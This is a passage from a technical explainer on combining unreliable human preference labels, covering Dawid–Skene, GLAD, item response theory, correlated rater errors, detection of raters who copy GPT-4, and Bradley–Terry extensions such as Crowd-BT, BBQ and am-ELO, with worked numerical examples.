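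If each vote were weighted by reliability itself, the three opponents would win instead, by 1.8 to 0.9. The logarithmic weight is zero for a rater who guesses at random and negative for one who is usually wrong, so a rater with reliability 0.1 is as useful as a rater with 0.9 if we know to reverse her votes. The weight also grows without limit as reliability approaches 1. A rater who passed ten of ten checks would get infinite weight if we estimated her reliability as 1.

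With only three raters, the weights rarely change the outcome. A rater with accuracy 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1 of being right, and a rater with accuracy 0.75 has odds of 3 to 1. One rater at 0.9 therefore exactly balances two opponents at 0.75, because $9=3\times3$, and would overturn their majority only if the product of their odds were below 9.

### Checking raters directly

A company can learn about a rater without comparing her to her colleagues by mixing in comparisons with known answers, such as one response that gets a sum right and another that gets it wrong. This also works when every other comparison has only one label. But the estimate converges slowly. If a rater is right on 75% of comparisons, 50 checks leave a standard error of

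$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times0.25}{50}}\approx0.06$$

A 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.63 to 0.87. Her optimal weight is 0.53 at the lower end and 1.90 at the upper end, more than three times as much. Halving the standard error would take 200 checks. Even 50 checks for each of MultiPref's 227 raters would require 11,350 labels, over a quarter of the dataset's size. Comparisons with known answers also tend to be clear-cut, so a rater's score on them may overstate her reliability on close ones.

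An expert can instead relabel a sample of the rater's ordinary work, but experts also make mistakes. A rater who is right 80% of the time and an expert who is right 90% of the time agree on only 74% of comparisons, so treating the expert as infallible would put the rater's reliability at 0.74 instead of 0.8. If one knows the expert's reliability, the agreement identity corrects for this: $(2 \times 0.74 - 1)/(2 \times 0.9 - 1) = 0.48/0.8 = 0.6$, so the rater's reliability is $(1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8$.

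When people legitimately prefer different responses, spot checks become less informative still. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a rater who gives a share $\eta$ of comparisons her full attention and flips a coin on the rest. When she pays attention, she chooses the first response with probability $p$, the share of the population that prefers it. The expert chooses it with probability $p_e$. They then agree with probability

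$$\frac{1+\bar c\,\eta}{2},\qquad \bar c=\text{the average of }4\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\left(p_e-\tfrac12\right)$$

If 80% of people prefer the same response on each comparison, and the expert chooses that response 80% of the time, $\bar c$ is 0.36. A fully attentive rater then agrees with the expert 68% of the time, and a rater who flips a coin on a fifth of her comparisons agrees 64.4% of the time. After 100 checks, the standard error of a rater's agreement rate is about 4.7 percentage points, which is larger than the 3.6-point difference between the two raters.

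For four preference datasets, Liu and colleagues calculated a lower bound on the errors of any test that uses checked labels to separate attentive from inattentive raters. They estimated the population's preferences from the datasets or from reward models. On three of the datasets, they found that such a test needs about 100 to 500 checked labels per rater, even if the checker knows the true share of people who prefer each response. The fourth, Skywork, needed far fewer because most of its comparisons have a clear winner. Liu and colleagues consider it infeasible to check 100 to 500 labels for a rater who labels 1,000 comparisons a week, since the experts doing the checking could label the data themselves.

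One proposal is to show the rater some comparisons twice. If a fully attentive rater contradicts herself with probability $\delta/2$, a rater with attentiveness $\eta$ gives matching labels with probability $\tfrac12+\eta(1-\delta)/2$. With $\delta=0.1$, the fully attentive rater ($\eta=1$) matches herself on 95% of repeats, and a rater with $\eta=0.8$ does so on 86%. After 100 repeats, the standard errors are about 2 and 3.5 percentage points, so the difference is much easier to see.

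The test measures attention, though, which is only part of reliability. A rater who always picks the longer response or remembers her earlier answers will match herself perfectly. So will one who always clicks the first response, unless the company swaps the order for the repeat. Self-consistency checks also lose much of their advantage over expert checks if $\delta$ is large, meaning that even careful raters often change their minds about close comparisons.

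A small set of known answers may be more useful for anchoring Dawid–Skene than for screening raters. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used two AI classifiers as raters, too few to recover reliabilities from agreement alone. The study set the starting values of the confusion matrices from 400 human labels. Known answers can also be used to calibrate weak raters instead of excluding them. In tests with AI judges, *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that using a fixed set of labelled examples to calibrate the whole panel usually worked better than using it to keep only the most accurate judges.

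### Does it beat a majority vote?

Dawid–Skene should help most when a few good raters work among many who guess. Bonald and Combes simulated 50 raters, each of whom labelled about a quarter of the questions. One was always right, two had a reliability of 0.775, and 47 guessed. Majority vote was wrong on 44% of the questions. Ten rounds of EM, initialized to make it more dependable, lowered the error rate to 28%, about the same as weighting with the true reliabilities.

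On six public datasets with known answers, the same method did much less well:

| Dataset | Raters | Labels per rater | Majority vote error | Error after 1 round of EM | Error after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 39 | 108 | 24% | 20% | 28% |
| Dog | 109 | 74 | 18% | 24% | 17% |
| Duchenne | 64 | 19 | 28% | 28% | 30% |
| RTE | 164 | 49 | 10% | 32% | 16% |
| Temp | 76 | 61 | 6% | 6% | 6% |
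| Web | 177 | 88 | 14% | 4% | 6% |

After ten rounds, EM was clearly better than the majority vote on one dataset, slightly better on another and worse on three. Bonald and Combes had already removed raters with fewer than ten labels, because otherwise none of the methods they tried consistently matched the majority vote. The web dataset, where EM cut the error by more than half, has the most labels overall and many labels per rater.

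*Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) covered 19 real datasets. A Bayesian version of Dawid–Skene had the highest average accuracy, but its advantage over majority vote was not statistically significant at the 5% level. A model that also estimates item difficulty did have a significant advantage, averaging 83.1% accuracy against 82.0% for majority vote. Confusion matrices helped on three datasets where raters behaved very differently depending on the right answer. In preference data, raters with a strong position bias would behave this way. When the order of the responses is random and raters mostly ignore it, a single number per rater is probably enough.

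Estimated weights can also make labels less accurate when raters' reliability varies by subject. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) constructs an example in which raters are expert in only one of two types of question. Dawid–Skene gives those experts most of the weight on both types and gets the other type wrong, while majority vote performs well. Similarly, a preference dataset of mostly programming questions could give good programmers too much weight on medical answers.

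These benchmarks mostly have several labels per question and an objective answer. Preference datasets often have fewer labels per question and less certain answers, so expecting larger gains on them would be optimistic.

### When errors are not independent

Suppose most raters pick the longer response 90% of the time, as in the earlier example where length is unrelated to quality. They agree with each other on 82% of comparisons, so the identity gives each of them a reliability of 0.9, although their true reliability is 0.5. A careful rater who ignores length agrees with them on 50% of comparisons, so her estimated reliability is 0.5 and her weight is zero. The method has accurately estimated how reliably each rater picks the longer response, and it therefore discards the labels of the only rater who judged quality.

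Correlated errors inflate estimates even when raters are judging quality. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ equal 1 when the respective rater errs and 0 otherwise, the agreement identity gains a term:

$$2a-1=(2p_1-1)(2p_2-1)+4\,\mathrm{Cov}(e_1,e_2)$$

Three raters with a true reliability of 0.8 would appear to have a reliability of 0.85 if the correlation between their errors were 0.21, and 0.92 if it were 0.56. Counting their votes as independent evidence then makes the error worse. In the table above, Ines and Jon gave identical labels on all eight comparisons. If Jon had copied Ines, their labels should be counted only once, and with the other numbers unchanged, the probability for S on comparison 8 would be 0.52 instead of 0.88.

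Raters who consult the same AI system would produce this pattern, and some probably do. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers about written answers from crowdworkers. Of the 100 who had run such studies, 44 had noticed AI-written responses. They also cite a finding that 34% of participants on Prolific, the platform that supplied MultiPref's raters, admitted using AI for open-ended questions. Neither figure measures AI use in preference labelling, where it would be harder to notice. The researchers who spotted AI use relied mainly on writing style and suspiciously fast completion, and only the speed would show up in preference labels.

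Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, tested whether Dawid–Skene can find cheating raters. They took MultiPref's labels and replaced up to 20% of the raters with simulated cheaters who submitted GPT-4's answers. They also added cheaters who guessed and others who nearly always gave the most common label. They scored each method by the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen real rater above a randomly chosen cheater, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Dawid–Skene averaged 0.68, but in the worst tenth of trials it scored 0.41 or less, meaning it tended to rank cheaters above real raters.

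Their own method averaged 0.85 using labels that the researchers obtained from GPT-4 themselves. It groups the comparisons by GPT-4's answer. Within each group, it measures how often two raters agree on the same comparison and subtracts how often one rater's label matches the other's label on a different comparison. A rater who copies GPT-4 gives nearly the same label throughout a group, so the two rates are almost equal and her score is close to zero. Raters who read the responses agree more often on the same comparison than on different ones, because they notice things that GPT-4's answer does not reflect.

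The method needs labels from a model similar to the one the cheaters use. When Zhang, Pang and colleagues drew the two sets of labels from different models, conditioning often left much of the correlation in place. Dawid–Skene often did better when the cheaters only guessed or repeated the common label. The cheaters were simulated, and the five models in the study are now old. A newer model whose choices are closer to people's might be harder to distinguish from them.

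Raters who consult different AI systems would not be independent either. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured errors on preference comparisons with trusted answers, using AI models as the judges. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation $\bar\rho$, they calculate how many independent judges would give an equally precise average:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

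Ten judges built from five smaller models had an average correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, making them equivalent to only 1.4. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. Raters who copied such models might well give more accurate labels on comparisons with clear answers, but their agreement would add little evidence.

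Some newer methods, including the one in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), model the dependence between judges directly. Hossain and colleagues instead use a small trusted set to estimate which judges err together and to choose a voting rule. On eight datasets about factual accuracy, their procedure chose plain majority vote every time. Detecting correlated errors therefore does not guarantee a better way to combine votes, but it does show how much to trust a unanimous vote.

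## How can a comparison's difficulty be estimated together with rater ability?

Dawid–Skene assumes that a rater's error rates are the same on every comparison with the same right answer. A rater who receives mostly close comparisons therefore looks unreliable, which is why Bai and colleagues' attempt to score their raters failed. Giving each comparison its own difficulty parameter and estimating it along with the raters' abilities addresses this. Educational testers faced the same problem much earlier, because a good student who sits a hard exam can score lower than a weaker student who sits an easy one.

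### Ability and difficulty in tests

Item response theory models each answer on a test as the result of a person's ability and a question's difficulty. In its simplest form, which Georg Rasch published in 1960, a person with ability $\theta_i$ answers a question of difficulty $b_j$ correctly with probability

$$P(\text{correct})=\sigma(\theta_i-b_j)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model applied to a person and a question, so a person whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

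The two-parameter model, which Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, trace to Allan Birnbaum's work of 1968, adds a discrimination $a_j$:

$$P(\text{correct})=\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i-b_j)\big)$$

Discrimination describes how sharply a question separates people of high and low ability. On a question with difficulty 0 and discrimination 2, a person with ability 1 succeeds 88% of the time and a person with ability −1 succeeds 12% of the time. If the discrimination is 0.5, those rates are 62% and 38%.

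Both formulas let the chance of success fall towards zero. That suits an open question in algebra, but someone choosing between two responses can be right half the time by guessing. A third parameter can therefore set a floor, which would be one half for two options. A fourth can set a ceiling below 100%, for questions that even the most able people sometimes miss. A floor of one half may not suit preference labels, though, because it rules out raters who are right less than half the time. Raters who know no traffic law, for example, may choose the response with the invented parking regulation far more often than not.

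### Estimating difficulty without an answer key

In 2009, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, proposed a model called GLAD, for "Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties". They wanted to sort images into two categories, but the mathematics is the same for choosing between two responses. The chance that rater $i$ labels comparison $j$ correctly is

$$P(\text{correct})=\sigma(\alpha_i\beta_j)$$

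Here $\alpha_i$ is the rater's ability, which is 0 for someone who guesses and negative for someone who is usually wrong. The positive number $\beta_j$ is the comparison's ease, and $1/\beta_j$ is its difficulty. Everyone is guessing when the ease is close to 0, and anyone with positive ability is almost certain to be right when it is very large.

| | Ease 1 | Ease 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ability 2 | 88% | 62% |
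| Ability 0.5 | 62% | 53% |

An able rater on the hard comparison does only as well as a weak rater on the easy one. The gap between the two raters shrinks from 26 percentage points on the easy comparison to 9 on the hard one, so labels on hard comparisons show little about who is good. In two-parameter terms, GLAD sets every difficulty $b_j$ to 0 and lets the discrimination vary. This fits the two summaries that differ by a synonym, where skill doesn't help, but not the parking fine example, where experts are mostly right and everyone else is mostly wrong. GLAD can't represent that pattern because it gives any rater with positive ability at least a 50% chance of being right.

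A teacher with an answer key can tell that a test question is hard when the whole class gets it wrong. GLAD has no answer key, so it can infer that a comparison is difficult only from disagreement among raters. If every rater chooses the worse response, GLAD will estimate that the comparison was very easy.

GLAD handles the unknown answers with EM, as Dawid–Skene does. In the E-step, the log-odds weight of a vote is now the rater's ability times the comparison's ease. If $\pi$ is the probability that the first response is better before anyone votes, and $x_{ij}$ is again 1 for a vote for the first response and −1 for the second, then

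$$\ln\frac{P(\text{first is better}\mid\text{votes})}{P(\text{second is better}\mid\text{votes})}=\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}+\beta_j\sum_i x_{ij}\alpha_i$$

In the M-step, Dawid–Skene can update its estimates by counting. GLAD has no such shortcut, because each label depends on a product of two unknowns, so it climbs the gradient of the expected log-likelihood $Q$ in small steps. Let $t_{ij}$ be the current probability that rater $i$'s label on comparison $j$ is correct. Leaving out the priors, the gradient is

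$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial\alpha_i}=\sum_j\beta_j\big(t_{ij}-\sigma(\alpha_i\beta_j)\big),\qquad \frac{\partial Q}{\partial\beta_j}=\sum_i\alpha_i\big(t_{ij}-\sigma(\alpha_i\beta_j)\big)$$

A rater's estimated ability rises if her labels match the current guesses of the correct labels more often than expected from her estimated ability, and easy comparisons count more in this update. A comparison's estimated ease rises if raters' labels match the current guess for it more often than expected, and able raters count more.

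For example, suppose three raters each start with an ability of 1, a comparison starts with an ease of 1, and the raters vote 2 to 1 for the first response. The log-odds for the first response are $1+1-1=1$, so its probability is 0.73. Each majority rater's label is correct with probability 0.73, as $\sigma(1)$ predicts, so this comparison gives no reason to change their estimated abilities. The third rater's label is correct with probability 0.27, which is 0.46 lower than predicted. That shortfall lowers the estimates of her ability and the comparison's ease by the same amount. One vote can't show whether she is a weak rater or the comparison is hard. If she agrees with the others elsewhere, her estimated ability recovers and the model attributes most of the disagreement to the comparison's difficulty.

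Whitehill and colleagues report that this took about ten minutes on a single processor core for a database of a million images. The accuracy of the inferred labels was also stable, averaging 85.74% over 50 simulated runs with a standard deviation of 0.024 percentage points.

### What difficulty does to a vote

For given rater abilities and even prior odds, difficulty in GLAD changes only the confidence in the result, because a comparison's ease $\beta$ multiplies every rater's weight equally. If one rater of ability 2 prefers the first response and two raters of ability 0.5 prefer the second, the log-odds for the first are $\beta(2-0.5-0.5)=\beta$. The first response's probability of being the better one is 0.73 at ease 1 and 0.56 at ease 0.25, so it wins in both cases.

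In a Rasch-type model, the log-odds weight of a vote is the rater's ability minus the comparison's difficulty, so difficulty can change which response wins. If one rater of ability 2 prefers the first response and two raters of ability 0.8 prefer the second, the first response wins by 2 to 1.6 at difficulty 0. At difficulty −1, an easier comparison, it loses by 3 to 3.6. Lowering the difficulty adds the same amount to every vote's weight, which helps the side with more voters.

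The same formula can give negative weights on hard comparisons. At difficulty 1, the two weaker raters have weights of −0.2, so their votes for the second response count as evidence for the first. That makes sense if the comparison misleads people of their ability, but not if they are guessing. Setting a floor of one half on the probability of a correct vote changes the weight to $\ln(1+2e^{\theta-b})$, which is always positive. With this weight, the two weaker raters together outweigh the able rater at difficulties 0 and 1, but the able rater outweighs them at difficulty 2.

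Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, fitted seven models to two datasets. In one, five dentists looked for decay in about 4,000 X-rays. In the other, nearly 200 Mechanical Turk workers judged whether one sentence implied another, for about 3,000 pairs. A two-parameter model that gave each rater separate abilities for positive and negative items predicted left-out ratings best on both datasets. Adding a guessing floor did not improve the predictions. Dawid–Skene predicted too many items with middling numbers of positive votes, which suggests that real items differ in difficulty. But none of the models matched the Mechanical Turk ratings closely, and the tests did not measure how often each model found the right answer.

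### GLAD's results

Difficulty can't overturn a vote directly in GLAD, but it can do so by changing the estimated abilities. Whitehill and colleagues showed this with a simulation of 50 labelers and 1,000 images, half of them easy and half hard. All labelers were right on the easy images. On the hard ones, good labelers were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%.

| Method | Errors |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 11.2% |
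| Dawid–Skene | 8.4% |
| GLAD | 4.5% |

The paper gives the ratio of good to bad labelers as 25 to 1, but its results fit only the reverse, about 2 good labelers and 48 bad ones. With 48 good labelers, a majority vote would almost never be wrong.

Across all images, a good labeler was right 97.5% of the time and a bad one 77%. A method that ignores difficulty uses these averages, so it gives a good labeler's vote about three times the weight of a bad labeler's. On the hard images, which are the only ones in dispute, it should get about 18 times the weight. The easy images raise the bad labelers' average accuracy so much that, being more numerous, they outvote the two good labelers. GLAD avoids this because a correct label on a very easy image barely affects its estimate of ability.

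A second set of simulations randomly drew the abilities of 4 to 20 labelers and the easiness of 2,000 images. GLAD made fewer errors than majority vote, especially with few labelers per image. This was to be expected, because the simulations generated the labels from GLAD's own model.

To test GLAD with real people, Whitehill and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to judge the sex of 100 "Greebles", computer-drawn creatures whose horns point up if male and down if female. They collected ten labels for each picture and randomly drew two to eight of them. GLAD was significantly more accurate than majority vote at every number of labels. Some of this advantage is unrelated to difficulty, because majority vote can tie when the number of labels is even, and it did worse in those cases.

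In a harder task, 20 workers provided 3,572 labels judging whether the smiles in 160 photographs were genuine. GLAD agreed with two certified experts on 78.12% of the photographs and majority vote on 71.88%, a difference of ten photographs. Calling every smile false would have scored 64%. The team then added up to 5,000 random labels and, separately, up to 750 labels that were mostly wrong. Majority vote became steadily less accurate, while GLAD's accuracy fell much less because it gave the random labelers little weight and reversed the votes of those who were mostly wrong.

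In *Truth Inference at Scale*, the model with item difficulty beat majority vote by only 1.1 percentage points, compared with about 6 for the smiles. The simulation suggests that the advantage is larger when poor raters greatly outnumber good ones and do well on the many easy comparisons.

### Why the scale must be fixed

If one doubles every ability in GLAD and halves every ease, all the products stay the same, and so does every predicted label. No amount of data can choose between the two versions. In the Rasch model, one can add 5 to every ability and every difficulty. The two-parameter model allows both changes at once. As Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, write it, in slightly different notation, the predictions survive the transformation

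$$\theta^*=\frac{\theta-m}{s},\qquad b^*=\frac{b-m}{s},\qquad a^*=s\,a,\qquad s>0$$

Analysts therefore have to choose a zero point and a unit. Land and Bikel add a penalty that pulls the abilities toward a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Whitehill and colleagues use priors, which are assumptions about the likely values before seeing any labels. Their priors for ability and for the logarithm of ease are both normal distributions with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Either way, an ability of 2 only has meaning relative to the other raters in the same analysis.

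The choice becomes a problem when groups of raters share no comparisons. One can then scale each group's abilities separately without changing any prediction, so one couldn't tell from any model whether InstructGPT's unscreened raters were better than the screened ones or just had easier comparisons. A prior that pulls both groups towards the same average ability would still produce an answer, but the answer would come from that assumption. Having both groups label a few dozen of the same comparisons would put their abilities on one scale.

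The sign also needs fixing because, as with agreement rates, competent raters and contrary ones can produce the same labels. GLAD's prior favours competent raters but still allows individual abilities to be negative. Han and colleagues forbid negative raters altogether. If $\alpha^{\text{sens}}$ and $\alpha^{\text{spec}}$ are a rater's log-odds of being right on positive and negative items, they set

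$$\alpha^{\text{sens}}=-\alpha^{\text{spec}}+\ln(1+e^{\eta})$$

The last term is always positive, so a rater can come arbitrarily close to labelling without regard to the item but can't do worse than that. They consider contrary raters unrealistic in ordinary crowdsourcing. The drawback is that a rater who misread the instructions and marked the worse response every time would be treated as a guesser, whereas GLAD could have reversed her votes.

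### How many labels a difficulty estimate needs

With one label per comparison, the labels contain no information about difficulty. If either response is equally likely to be better, a rater picks the first with probability one half, whether the comparison is trivial or impossible. Most preference data has one label per comparison, so GLAD cannot estimate difficulty from it.

Five labels are better but still few. When raters are evenly split, the standard error of the vote share is

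$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{5}}\approx0.22$$

Getting it down to 0.05 would take 100 labels, so difficulty estimates based on only a few labels are crude. If five equally able raters label a comparison, the vote can only be 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2. The best-fitting estimate of each rater's chance of labeling it correctly is 100% for a 5–0 vote, 79% for 4–1 and 50% for 3–2. A single changed vote can therefore move the estimated difficulty from moderately easy to impossible.

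Five raters of ability 1.5 are each right 82% of the time on comparisons of ease 1 and 59% on comparisons of ease 0.25. They split 3–2 on 22% of the easier comparisons and 58% of the harder ones. If both kinds are equally common, more than a quarter of the 3–2 votes come from the easier comparisons.

*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review of these methods, notes that modelling difficulty increases the number of parameters. In MultiPref, estimating one reliability for each of the 227 raters leaves about 184 labels per parameter. Adding an ease parameter for each of the 10,461 comparisons reduces that to fewer than four, and using two parameters per comparison would reduce it to about two.

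Priors keep such estimates from becoming extreme, but with so little data they also determine much of the result. GLAD's prior puts the typical ease at $e\approx2.7$, where a rater of average ability is right 94% of the time. That is optimistic for preference labels, because the agreement among InstructGPT's screened raters corresponds to a reliability of about 0.84. With GLAD's prior, a 3–2 vote among raters of ability 1.5 gives an estimated 76% chance that the label is correct. Centring the prior on an ease of 1 lowers the estimate to 69% for the same votes.

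Learning the prior from the data is safer, and statisticians call this pooling or hierarchical modelling. Han and colleagues estimate the average ability and its spread across all raters, then use these to pull the estimates for raters with few labels toward the average. If the learned prior is equivalent to 20 imaginary labels, 16 of them correct, a rater who got 10 out of 10 right has an estimated reliability of $26/30=0.87$ instead of 1, and her weight is 1.87 instead of infinite. The estimate for a rater who got 190 out of 200 right falls only from 0.95 to 0.94.

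*Bayesian modeling of multi-species labeling errors in ecological studies* (2024) tested pooling on labels of the species present in each recording. With few labels per recording, the pooled models were generally much better and depended less on the choice of prior. When labels were very scarce, the simpler of two pooled models estimated people's skill better, even on data that violated its assumptions. For preference data with two or three labels per comparison, this favours a simple model of difficulty. Such a model could pool comparisons by subject or prompt, or start from another model's predictions of difficulty if those predictions prove accurate.

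### Evidence from AI graders

Work on AI models that grade students' answers shows how much less precise difficulty estimates are than ability estimates. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, had 17 small open-weight language models grade short science answers from two public datasets. Each model chose one of five grades, such as "correct" or "contradictory", and counted as right if it matched the experts' grade. The team fitted a Rasch model with an extra term for how well each grader did on each question, since many students had answered the same question. They decided against a two-parameter model because it would have needed another parameter for every answer.

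To check the precision of the estimates, they simulated grades from the fitted model and estimated everything again. The new abilities had a correlation of at least 0.998 with the originals, and the new difficulties about 0.90. They also split the real data. Abilities estimated from two halves of the answers had a correlation of over 0.99, but difficulties estimated from two halves of the graders had a correlation of only 0.79. Each difficulty was estimated from only 8 or 9 grades in a half, far fewer than the number of answers used for each ability. If the graders were interchangeable, the Spearman–Brown formula from test theory would predict a correlation of roughly 0.64 between difficulties from two groups of four. Preference raters have no answer key, so one should expect lower correlations from them.

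Additional grades help only if they come from different graders. Takayama and Shimizu point out that asking the same model repeatedly reduces random noise but does not add an independent respondent. The same is true of showing a comparison to one rater twice.

Cong and colleagues also found that graders with similar overall scores could differ in how fast their accuracy fell on harder answers. On the hardest fifth of one dataset, Gemma-3-12B graded 16.6% of answers correctly and Llama-3.1-8B 2.1%. The decline is partly built in, because the team sorted the answers by the same graders' mistakes. More surprisingly, both models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing among five grades. They were making the same mistake on the hardest answers rather than guessing, often by choosing "partially correct".

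Some of those mistakes may be errors in the answer key. Land and Bikel looked for wrong labels in seven benchmarks, four of them collections of preference comparisons, using the answers of 114 AI models. For each item, they tested whether abler models were more likely to agree with the official answer, which suggests a hard item, or less likely, which suggests a wrong label. Of the 200 items that looked most suspicious, 95% had wrong labels, compared with 81.5% when they ranked items with GLAD. GPT-5.4 decided which labels were wrong by weighing the opinions of several strong models, so the test may favour a method that relies on strong models. The result still shows that a single number for difficulty can fail to distinguish a hard comparison from one whose recorded answer is wrong.

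Item response theory can also handle graded judgements. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) models AI judges' scores with a separate threshold for each step of the scale. It treats different wordings of the judge's prompt as test items and the quality of the judged text as the ability. Similar thresholds could describe how much better a response must be before a rater calls it "much better".

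### Relabel old comparisons or label new ones?

A second label on the same comparison partly repeats the first, and the overlap is larger when the raters are more reliable. We can measure the lost information in bits, where one bit is enough to settle which of two responses is better. Three labels from raters with a reliability of 0.7 provide 0.36 bits in total if they go to three different comparisons and 0.31 if they all go to one, a loss of 14%. At a reliability of 0.9, the figures are 1.59 and 0.86, a loss of 46%.

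*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measured the benefit of additional votes on three datasets in which several people labelled the emotions in dialogues. The first additional vote on an item reduced the error in predicting the panel's labels by 0.58, 0.58 and 0.18 nats, a unit of log loss. The second reduced it by 0.22, 0.18 and 0.07. With a fixed budget, spreading labels over many items beat concentrating them on a few in all 15 settings, significantly so in 14. The paper warns against treating this as a universal rule, and its goal was to predict a panel's votes across many items, which differs somewhat from training a reward model.

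If every comparison gets only one label, there is no way to estimate reliability or difficulty. A compromise is to collect repeat labels for only some comparisons. With a budget of 10,000 labels, one could label 8,000 comparisons once and another 400 five times each. If 40 raters split the 2,000 repeat labels evenly, each would have 50 labels to check against other raters' labels. That is enough to notice a rater who guesses, but not to rank the good raters.

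Choosing which comparisons to repeat also helps. If two raters agree, a third can't change the majority, so a third label is needed only when they disagree. This gives the same result as always asking three people, but with raters whose reliability is 0.7 it takes an average of 2.42 labels per comparison. Whitehill and colleagues suggest choosing each new label by how much it would reduce uncertainty. Sometimes the best choice is a label from a rater whose ability is poorly known, since a better estimate of her ability improves the results on everything she has labelled.

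Such a procedure needs a rule for when to give up on a comparison, or the closest ones will consume the budget. For a majority vote to be right 90% of the time, three raters of ability 1.5 are enough at ease 1, but about 47 are needed at ease 0.25. Whether the extra labels are worth paying for depends on their use. Land and Bikel note that pairs of nearly equal responses may be usable for training, where noise averages out over many examples, but make poor benchmark items, because a benchmark treats each label as the truth. For a test set, it makes sense to collect repeated labels and drop the comparisons that remain close, while most of a training budget should go to new comparisons.

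## How are unreliable raters handled when models are ranked from votes?

When models are ranked from votes, their scores provide most of the information about difficulty, because a comparison is usually hard when the two models are about equally good. The same models are compared repeatedly, so thousands of votes help to estimate a small number of scores. Twenty models, for example, form 190 pairs but have only 20 scores. Inferring difficulty from the scores avoids a separate difficulty parameter for every comparison, but it ignores differences between prompts, since a strong and a weak model may answer an easy question equally well. Several extensions of the Bradley–Terry model keep these scores and add a parameter for each rater.

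### Reversing, guessing and blurred judgement

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, proposed Crowd-BT. A rater forms a judgement as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, reports it with probability $\eta$, and reports the reverse with probability $1-\eta$. If $\Delta$ is the quality gap between candidates $i$ and $j$, she votes for $i$ with probability

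$$P_{\text{Crowd-BT}}=\eta\,\sigma(\Delta)+(1-\eta)\,\sigma(-\Delta)$$

Luo and colleagues use the same formula for training data, but with a separate reliability for each comparison instead of each rater.

Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, assume that an unreliable rater guesses. In their model, BBQ, she makes a real judgement with probability $q$ and flips a coin otherwise:

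$$P_{\text{BBQ}}=q\,\sigma(\Delta)+(1-q)\,\tfrac12$$

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, multiply the quality gap by the rater's ability $\theta$:

$$P_{\text{am-ELO}}=\sigma(\theta\Delta)$$

This formula replaces the comparison's ease in GLAD with the quality gap between the two models, and multiplies that gap by the rater's ability. Low ability therefore shrinks the effect of every gap, which brings the rater's votes closer to chance.

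Crowd-BT and BBQ look different but often make identical predictions. Because $\sigma(-\Delta)=1-\sigma(\Delta)$, the Crowd-BT formula is equal to

$$(2\eta-1)\,\sigma(\Delta)+(1-\eta)$$

Setting $q=2\eta-1$ turns this into the BBQ formula. A rater who reverses 10% of her judgements therefore votes exactly like one who guesses 20% of the time, since half of the guesses match the judgement she would have made. The equivalence holds whenever $\eta$ is at least 0.5, so the two kinds of rater are impossible to distinguish from votes alone, however many are collected.

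At a gap of 1, a flawless rater votes for the better candidate 73.1% of the time. With $\eta=0.9$, $q=0.8$ and $\theta=0.776$, all three models give 68.5%:

$$0.9\times0.731+0.1\times0.269=0.685,\qquad 0.8\times0.731+0.2\times0.5=0.685,\qquad \sigma(0.776\times1)=0.685$$

At larger gaps, am-ELO's predictions separate from the others:

| Quality gap | Flawless rater | Crowd-BT ($\eta=0.9$) or BBQ ($q=0.8$) | am-ELO ($\theta=0.776$) |
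|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 68% | 68% |
| 2 | 88% | 80% | 83% |
| 4 | 98% | 89% | 96% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 90% | 99.8% |

In am-ELO, the error rate of a rater with positive ability approaches zero as the gap in strength between the two models grows. In Crowd-BT and BBQ, a rater can still err 10% of the time on even the most lopsided comparison. Crowd-BT and BBQ therefore better describe raters who click without reading, since they are as careless about obvious comparisons as about close ones, while am-ELO better describes raters who read carefully but miss subtle differences.

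The choice also determines how much one bad vote affects the ranking. Suppose a candidate leads another by 4 and this rater votes for the weaker one. In the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, the vote narrows the gap with a gradient of 0.98, compared with 0.74 in am-ELO and only 0.12 in Crowd-BT and BBQ. BBQ assigns an 87% probability that the vote was a guess, so the vote has little effect.

Some raters pick the better candidate less often than they would by guessing. When two candidates' scores differ by 1, Crowd-BT with $\eta=0.1$ and am-ELO with $\theta=-0.776$ both predict that such a rater picks the better one 31.5% of the time. Both models can therefore reverse her votes, as GLAD does. In BBQ, this probability can't fall below 50%, which it reaches at $q=0$, so BBQ can only ignore her votes.

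### Which end is the top?

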